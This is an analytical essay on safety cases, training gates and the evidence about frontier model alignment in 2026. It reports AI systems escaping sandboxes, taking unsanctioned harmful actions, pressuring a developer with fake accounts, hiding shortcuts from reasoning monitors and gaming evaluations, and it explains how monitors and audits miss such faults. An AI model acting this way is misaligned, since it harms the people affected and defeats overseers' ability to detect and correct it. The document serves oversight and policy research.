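A safety case begins with a claim that could turn out to be false. The developer divides it into smaller claims, argues that these would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. Assumptions are whatever the developer relies on without proof. A defeater is a finding that would make the case fail. Developers should list the defeaters they can think of before a training run starts, because an awkward result is easy to explain away once the run is under way.

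Suppose a company wants to train model B, which will be more capable than its best existing model, A. A short case might look like this:

| Part | Case for training model B |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the company trains B in an isolated computing cluster and nobody uses it yet, the risk that B gets out and does serious harm is acceptably low. |
| Argument | The isolation will hold. If B finds a gap anyway, monitoring will detect it and an automatic halt will end the run before B can do much. |
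| Evidence | Model A and human specialists attacked the cluster for four weeks and, after the last repairs, found no way out. The halt worked in all 50 drills. |
| Assumptions | B is not much better than A at breaking out. The drills resemble a real escape. |
| Defeaters | Tests during training put B's hacking skill well above the forecast. B makes unexplained contact with an outside network. The halt fails. |

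Fifty drills without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The company would need about 300 clean drills to rule out a rate above 1%, though it could run many of them at once. The assumption about B's skill is harder to support because nobody can test B before it exists. The company has to forecast B's abilities from smaller runs and earlier models, and stop if B exceeds the forecast. OpenAI's September incident would have invalidated this safety case on two counts, because a model reached an outside network and the automatic shutdown then failed.

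*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of safety argument: inability (the model lacks the dangerous capability), control (safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the capability) and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). The case for B is mostly a control argument. It makes no claim about what B would try to do, which may be acceptable while B is confined. Once staff want to give B internet access and real work, the control argument weakens and the company has to rely more on evidence of alignment, which is much harder to get.

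### How a gate divides up a hold

Suppose each safety case takes ten weeks to finish once the previous model is complete. The company holds for ten weeks, trains a model, and holds again. Over four generations it spends 40 weeks holding, but never more than ten at a time.

The length of each hold depends on how long the safety work takes. Engineers can shorten it by building the halting system and writing the drills while A is still in training. The test in which A attacks the cluster has to wait until A exists, so it sets a minimum length for the hold. If A keeps finding new holes, the hold gets longer without anyone having to declare an emergency. If everything is ready early, there may be hardly any hold.

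A company that wanted to face fewer gates could take bigger steps between models. Doubling the size of each step would halve the number of gates, but one model's failure to break out would be weaker evidence of what the next could do. Whoever runs the gates therefore needs a way to measure how far ahead of the last model the next one will be.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 for frontier reinforcement learning runs cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

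IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main operational rules:

- Several senior leaders review the safety case, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
- The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account.
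- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.
- Developers can trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or to grade other models, so that they can undo its influence.

The veto is strict as written, since one doubtful leader can stop a run that everyone else supports. But all the named reviewers work for the developer, and some are responsible for delivering the model. The rule on alerts would not have stopped the September run, because staff acknowledged the alert promptly. The automatic stop in OpenAI's November system covers that case.

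The tracing rule addresses a danger that the example case for model B leaves out. If A is misaligned and the company used it to write B's training data or score B's answers, B may learn the same faults even in a perfectly secure cluster. A company that discovered this late would have to reopen the case for B, which it could do only if it had recorded where it used A.

### Limits that loosen as safeguards improve

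Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

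These are conditions for loosening the limits, and the proposal has none for ending them altogether. Altman and Brockman accept that the limits might never loosen all the way, and write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. However, Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the current proposal, because a limit without a number cannot stop anyone. With a number and an outside judge, it could hold development back for as long as monitoring failed to improve.

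The yardstick OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is ten, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. A better model might have a perplexity of five. Over a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token, the formula is

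perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

The exponent is the model's pretraining loss, so perplexity and loss rise and fall together, and lower is better.

To predict the next line of a proof well, a model must have learned some mathematics as well as grammar. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of text. He published OpenAI's text-prediction scores going back to GPT-3.5, although they help competitors see where the company stands. He also asked other developers to adopt shared standards based partly on this measure.

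Perplexity has some practical advantages as a limit. A developer can measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts and before anyone uses the model. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. A METR staff member, speaking personally, makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, arguing that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

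### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary, sets out these drawbacks with his figures.

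One drawback of loss is that it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149).

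Kaplan also objects that developers can shift a model's score by changing how they train it or how they format the test. Under a cap, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is, and making a score worse is easy. In an extreme example from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is.

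Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's experience supports this worry, since the company named its reinforcement learning environments as one source of its agents' rule-breaking in the summer.

Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on a capability index to the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Companies subject to a real cap would move staff and computers to the stages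 it did not cover, so Ivanov treats a halving of the pace as the most a cap could achieve. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

OpenAI's scores suggest that the effect of a cap varies a great deal over time. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much alike, although they are almost three years apart. A cap at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI's main line of models in that period. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, however, so a cap would now be a bigger obstacle. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it.

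It is also unclear where to put the limit. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart, nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A regulator can't yet set one limit for all companies either, because each company measures loss on its own code, and only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Kaplan would track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evasion matters most for OpenAI's first threshold, since a model that predicts text no better than its predecessor may still be better at hiding what it does. Perplexity could help regulators judge the size of a step within one company, but the safety case would still have to show that the step was acceptable.

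### What companies have promised about stopping and restarting

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that include something like a gate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were insufficient. A good clause of this kind specifies when the pause ends. It names a measurable sign of danger and the safeguards required once that sign appears, and it commits the company to pause until those safeguards are in place.

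Few companies' safety frameworks set clear conditions for pausing or restarting development. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. On pausing, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who could make or veto the decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Unless a company defines that limit, outsiders cannot tell when it ought to stop or when it has done enough to restart.

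The state of the science explains only part of this vagueness. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. But the scores measure written promises, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its promises. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 under a framework that let it write its own condition for continuing.

Anthropic, which had the highest score, has since weakened its promise to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy made that promise unilaterally. The February 2026 revision does not, on the reasoning that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that when frameworks measure a company's risk against its competitors', standards across the industry can decline together.

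The law gives these promises limited force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a company promised only to consider pausing, it would be hard to show that it had broken that promise.

Amodei wants legislation to go further. Besides the longer waiting period and the government power to block unsafe models, his outline requires risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The assessments and audits could supply most of a safety case, and the government could use its blocking power if the case failed. To stop dangerous training as well as dangerous releases, officials would need to see the case before the training run began. They would also need a rule for runs they had not finished examining, because with only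 a power to block, a run goes ahead unless officials act.

### Westover's case against relying on safety cases now

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project thinks requiring safety cases is the wrong way to slow down at present. Under the scheme Westover considers, a company must argue convincingly that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if outside auditors are not convinced. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

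The best reply is that a case for training one more model can be much narrower. The example case for model B had to show only that the company could contain B, not that B was aligned. If a company cannot make even that case, the condition is meant to stop it from training the model. This reply gets weaker as models improve, because containment tests depend on A being a fair stand-in for B, and a developer gains little from a model it can never let out of containment. At some point somebody has to make the harder case, which Westover thinks nobody can make at present.

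Westover expects auditors to give way to commercial pressure in that situation, because the safety cases would be complicated and the standards for judging them would be unsettled. Dangerous development would then continue with the auditors' approval. Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

Stelling and colleagues' findings support this fear, since companies have kept their commitments vague and in some cases weakened them without a clear justification. A written case at least commits the developer to specific claims. If the developer must publish the case's defeaters before the run starts, outsiders can see afterwards whether any occurred. Companies could lobby to shorten a fixed waiting period, just as they could lobby an auditor. But a legislature would have to cut six months to two in public, whereas an auditor can lower a standard by accepting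 a slightly worse argument. Westover has the stronger argument on this point, unless the cases and the auditors' reasons are public.

Westover also argues that a gate on deployment acts too late, and compares it to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms long before it deployed a dangerous model. Rival companies and governments would have little reason to trust a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now makes a sacrifice they can see. A gate on deployment also gives companies a reason to keep their strongest models out of public view and to avoid tests in which the models might misbehave.

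Moving the gate to the start of training addresses much of this. OpenAI's guidelines apply before a run continues, and a safety case can include a claim that the weights could not be stolen. If the gate also covers use by the company's own staff, a developer gains less by keeping a model in-house. Theft of algorithms is harder to deal with, because researchers discover them in everyday work between the big runs, which the gate doesn't cover. An earlier gate also does little for trust between rivals if the safety cases keep passing and nobody ever stops. A waiting period or a cap on research computing power would help with both problems, and companies could adopt either alongside safety cases.

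Westover concedes that such a gate might also hold for too long. An adversary could then build powerful AI first, and people would wait longer for the benefits. When nobody knows what a good safety case looks like, a strict auditor can reject everything, just as a compliant one can approve everything. Smaller steps reduce the danger of an endless hold, because a developer who cannot justify a large increase in capability may still be able to justify a small one. A regulator could also weigh the risks of waiting, as Carlsmith recommends, but an impatient company could then cite those risks as another reason to go ahead.

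For now, Westover would use rules that don't require judging a particular model. One would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, and another would bar them from using models made after January 2026. A third would cut the computing power used for AI research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Part of the time gained would go to developing a science of risk assessment. Westover would also seek an international ban on AI development that lasts until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Ending that ban would require the kind of evidence that safety cases are supposed to contain, so Westover's objection is to relying on safety cases before that science exists.

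## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review: would today's alignment evidence be enough?

One way to test Westover's objection is to ask whether a real argument that a model is safe would justify building the next one. In its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that the most capable models it had on 15 July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Those were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic wrote the report to account for existing models, not to end a hold, but a judge deciding whether to end one would probably receive something similar.

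### The argument that the risk was low

The most relevant part of the report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic worries that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. The company lists eight ways this could happen, including a model sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying its own weights to outside computers. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" previously. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

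Anthropic argues separately about faults it knows of and faults it may have missed:

| Misalignment | How likely it is | Why Anthropic expects no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | Certain, because Anthropic has seen them | The faults seen so far are not catastrophic, and safeguards would probably limit the harm |
| Unknown severe faults that appear in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely | Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm |
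| Unknown severe faults that appear only in particular situations | Harder to rule out | A current model would have to get too many things right to succeed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm |

Much of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could get around the oversight Anthropic relies on, for instance by planning something harmful without showing it in its written reasoning. Years of finding no severe hidden fault are good evidence that there is none if the models can't do this, but much weaker evidence if they can. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and adds that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that a model's abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

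### METR's verdict

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

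Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods matters more for deciding whether to end a hold than its agreement about the risk. Evidence supports a claim only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. If the risk had been higher and Anthropic's methods had missed it, the company could have published much the same report with the same rating.

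METR did accept an inability argument, but such an argument stops holding when models become more capable. A judge who ended a hold because current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe would be allowing developers to build models that may not be too weak. The argument could still justify a small step if someone could measure how much more capable the next model would be. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers would therefore have to renew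 the inability argument for each new model while their measurements became less reliable.

Once models are capable enough to do serious harm, whoever judges their safety needs evidence about what they would try to do. Five kinds of evidence are available, and all may become harder to gather. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident.

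### Behaviour in tests

The most direct method is to put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and see what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this with Mythos 5, though its aim was to measure hacking skill. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

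A result like this is strong enough evidence to conclude, without a long statistical argument, that Mythos 5 was not reliably aligned in that setting. Good results are harder to interpret, as Anthropic found with four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never set an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

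Anthropic then built such an exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in these tests about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated, so the drop may not mean that they are better aligned. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation, because adding more alignment exercises reduced one of the underlying faults on a test that it had kept out of training. Even so, a model that misbehaves 30% of the time in these tests would fail any reasonable exit test.

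Researchers keep finding new faults when they test models in new scenarios. In high-stakes simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found frontier models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. A successor may pass all of these tests because its developer has trained it on similar ones. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

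### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a successor does pass. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model taking a billion actions a day across all its users would fail 300,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, and most failures would be minor or easy to catch. But to lower the upper bound to one failure a day, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure, which would take 300 days at ten million trials a day.

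Independence is also hard to achieve. A developer may reach 10,000 trials by running 100 scenarios 100 times each, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will usually do so again. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With m at 100 and r at 0.5, the 10,000 trials are equivalent to about 198 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. New scenarios therefore add much more evidence than repeats, but people have to think of them, which is slower than running a computer for longer.

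A model that recognises tests causes a deeper problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose, at worst, that a model always behaves well when it has this suspicion, and that it rarely has it in real work. If q is the share of tests in which it is suspicious, only the rest are informative:

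upper bound = 3 / (n × (1 − q))

If q is 0.96, only 400 of the 10,000 clean trials are informative. The bound is then 0.75%, which allows up to 7.5 million failures a day at a billion daily actions. Even this bound assumes that the remaining 4% of cases resemble real work, and that a model that writes nothing about being tested doesn't suspect that it is. If the model recognises every test in which misbehaviour would be tempting, none of the trials are informative, however many are run.

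The 96% figure does not show that suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave well. A model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one, and if it is equally suspicious in real work, it might behave equally well there. Suspicion can also make test results worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They may have treated the harm as unreal, in which case they might behave better in the real world. A judge therefore cannot correct the failure rate for evaluation awareness without knowing how suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

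Some evidence suggests that an audience affects a model's answers. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, it acknowledged possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

Researchers can test how well an audit works by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated systems that score chatbots' answers, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

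An audit with a known detection rate lets a judge work out how much a clean result should count. Suppose the judge starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim of this kind. If the audit detects such aims 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the suspicion to 2.7%:

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 0.027

If a successor hides its aims so well that the audit detects them only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion from 10% to 9.1%. The auditors would give the judge the same clean report in both cases. Four teams are also too few to establish a detection rate, since three successes out of four are compatible with a rate from about 19% to 99%.

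The larger uncertainty is whether planted faults resemble those that training produces by accident. In its risk report, Anthropic relies partly on its experience of deliberately training misaligned models. The faults in those models were not subtle, so the company expected to notice anything similar in its real models. It became less confident after the Hugging Face incident in July.

Even so, developers could improve this kind of evidence the most during a hold. They could plant many different faults, have separate teams look for them and publish the detection rates. But the results would apply only to models at the current level of capability, so someone would have to repeat the exercise with each more capable model.

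### Inspecting a model's internals

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may still reveal its deception in its internal activity. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether linear probes could find such signs. A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it runs. The researchers trained probes on honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3, an open model made by Meta, then tried them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. With the probes set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

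These rates are impressive, but the researchers did not think them good enough for a robust defence. At a billion actions a day, a 1% false alarm rate would produce ten million false alarms daily. The probes also learned from cases where the researchers already knew which answers were deceptive, which nobody would know in a real incident.

Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 shows how much harder that is. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, and researchers wanted to know whether its internal activity matched what it wrote. Their analyses "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. This helped support other evidence but was not enough to decide the question alone.

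Researchers would need to train new probes for a successor and show that they worked, because a more capable model may represent deception differently. It may also have faults that involve no deception. Opus 4.7, for example, openly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Overseers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts much more easily than its internal activity, but it is hard to keep that reasoning informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

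An auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model had partly learned to leave the evidence out. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The result comes from one run, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but it shows that training can damage this evidence unintentionally. Anthropic has had a similar problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to a disclosure that the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

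A judge could at least ask a developer to show, from complete training records, that no reward or penalty ever depended on the model's reasoning. Someone can check those records without deciding whether the model is aligned. The records would not prove that the reasoning is complete, since models leave things out even without such rewards or penalties.

Mythos 5 also wrote biased reasoning, which Anthropic's staff initially took at face value. On 30 July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could reach was simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic also told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back.

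A longer investigation changed the company's view. Researchers went back to points in the transcript, edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and ran it again from there. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task, and that the company should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what it believed.

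Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably.

### The record of what models have done

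A developer can also look at what its models have already done, whereas every other kind of evidence involves predicting how a model will behave in real conditions. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises, tests and logs of agents working for other agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

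This result is strong because the search was so large, and the search also covered situations that nobody designed as an alignment test. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the incidents, which dated from January. Anthropic found it only in August, after staff discovered another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. A developer that resumes soon after an incident, as OpenAI did in August, may not yet know everything its models have done. Anthropic also used a Claude model to review the flagged transcripts, so the result depends partly on whether people can trust AI systems with safety work.

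This record grows during a hold because the existing models stay in use. Another six months would give a judge more real behaviour to assess, including rare situations and slow-moving problems. But it would all come from the existing models, and a successor will have opportunities that they never had. Good behaviour from a model that couldn't have escaped is weak evidence of how a model that could escape would behave.

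Interpreting the record also takes time. Anthropic took until 23 October to publish its alignment assessment of the incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August. METR's independent investigation of Anthropic's other four incidents was to run for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. A hold would need to allow for such delays after each serious incident, even if the developer fixed the immediate security problem within days.

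Outsiders may also be unable to check the reasoning behind a verdict. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, for example, was heavily redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own view. Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that the more urgent job is to produce better evidence about the risk.

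### The strongest evidence researchers have proposed

On the evidence of 2026, a judge could reasonably let Anthropic keep using its July models with close monitoring, but could not conclude that a much more capable successor would be aligned. Combining the five kinds of evidence would help, especially if audits had found a wide range of planted faults and developers had kept the model's reasoning free of training pressure. But a model good at hiding its aims could pass several of these checks by hiding them, so multiplying the checks' error rates would understate the risk.

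Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers three stronger technical conditions that might justify relaxing a limit on AI development, but does not think any of them would be sufficient alone. A demanding exit rule could require all three.

Adversarial testing for a fixed time is the candidate closest to being available. Developers pay skilled testers to look for an input that makes a system produce harmful output, and the system passes if they don't find one. In Finke's example, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, it took less than five days for several people to find methods that worked on all ten. Regulators could adopt such a test now, with longer trials and more testers. But it mainly measures resistance to misuse, and a system that refuses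 every harmful request may still pursue harmful aims of its own.

A full account of a model's internal features would address those aims more directly. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a distinct concept, such as a place, a grammatical rule or the idea of being tested. Researchers would have to list every feature, describe when each arises and show that together they explain the model's output. A complete list would have to include any hidden aim, so a model could not avoid detection just by behaving well in tests.

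That is still a distant goal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the features behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model even then. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, and even those explanations were partial. Finke notes that the goal has no agreed, precise version that could serve as an exit condition. Researchers would first have to settle how much unexplained activity is acceptable, because a rare but dangerous aim might involve very little activity.

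The most ambitious candidate is a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements. In the plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that Finke takes as representative, researchers would extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned and write it as ordinary code. They would then attach a proof that the code meets a stated requirement, and a computer could check the proof before running the code. Such a proof might rule out harmful output or limit its probability. It would cover every permitted input, so the guarantee would not depend on how many tests anyone had run or whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

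AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, so producing the proof may no longer be the main obstacle. Researchers still can't extract the whole algorithm from a frontier model, which would require much the same progress as a full account of its features. They would also have to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check. It is easy to state formally that a program must never send data to an unapproved address, but whether an agent misleads its users depends on what they know and how they will interpret its words. Finke reports that many AI developers treat provably safe systems as intractable, and suggests that an exit condition should also require such systems to deliver a significant share of the economic benefit expected from unrestricted AI.

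## Holding until AI systems can be trusted with alignment research

A full account of a model's features, or a proof that it is safe, may be many years away. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, has proposed an exit criterion that developers might meet sooner. They would hold capability near the level of top human experts until they had AI systems trustworthy enough for deference, which means relying on their judgement in work that people do not or cannot check. Those systems would then take over alignment research and guide decisions about what to build next.

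Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives the fullest account of deferring to AI systems, and is written mainly for developers who have to hurry. Under full deference, AI systems do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival projects, and make strategic decisions. People decide long-term questions, such as how the world should be governed, and can still correct the systems or shut them down.

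Capability would not necessarily start growing again once this criterion was met. The systems might recommend training a stronger model at once or waiting for years. Greenblatt worries that a company could reject advice to slow down, or tell its systems from the start to go as fast as possible, and that either would destroy some of the value of deferring to them.

### Why hold at the level of top experts

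Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme (pursue hidden aims while pretending to be aligned), and people can follow more of what they do. Building more capable systems before deferring is also dangerous. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that systems matching the top human experts could set off recursive self-improvement, and that AI research is fairly easy to verify, which helps AI systems become good at it.

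A more capable system would work faster but save little time overall. Work that takes people a year takes 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times, a difference of less than three weeks. People may first need months to make deference safe.

It may be impossible to stop at exactly this level. If deference requires systems that learn from limited data as efficiently as top experts, those systems could quickly become superhuman, because they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that deference does not require this ability, but has no solution if it does.

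### Why this is easier than aligning superintelligence

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes a similar goal, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product): an AI system that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would fit this description, so an alignment MVP cannot be harder to build. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, because the system need not be far more capable than the people overseeing it.

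He takes the term from Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), Leike considers building a trusted, human-level alignment researcher a "much easier" goal than aligning AI smarter than people.

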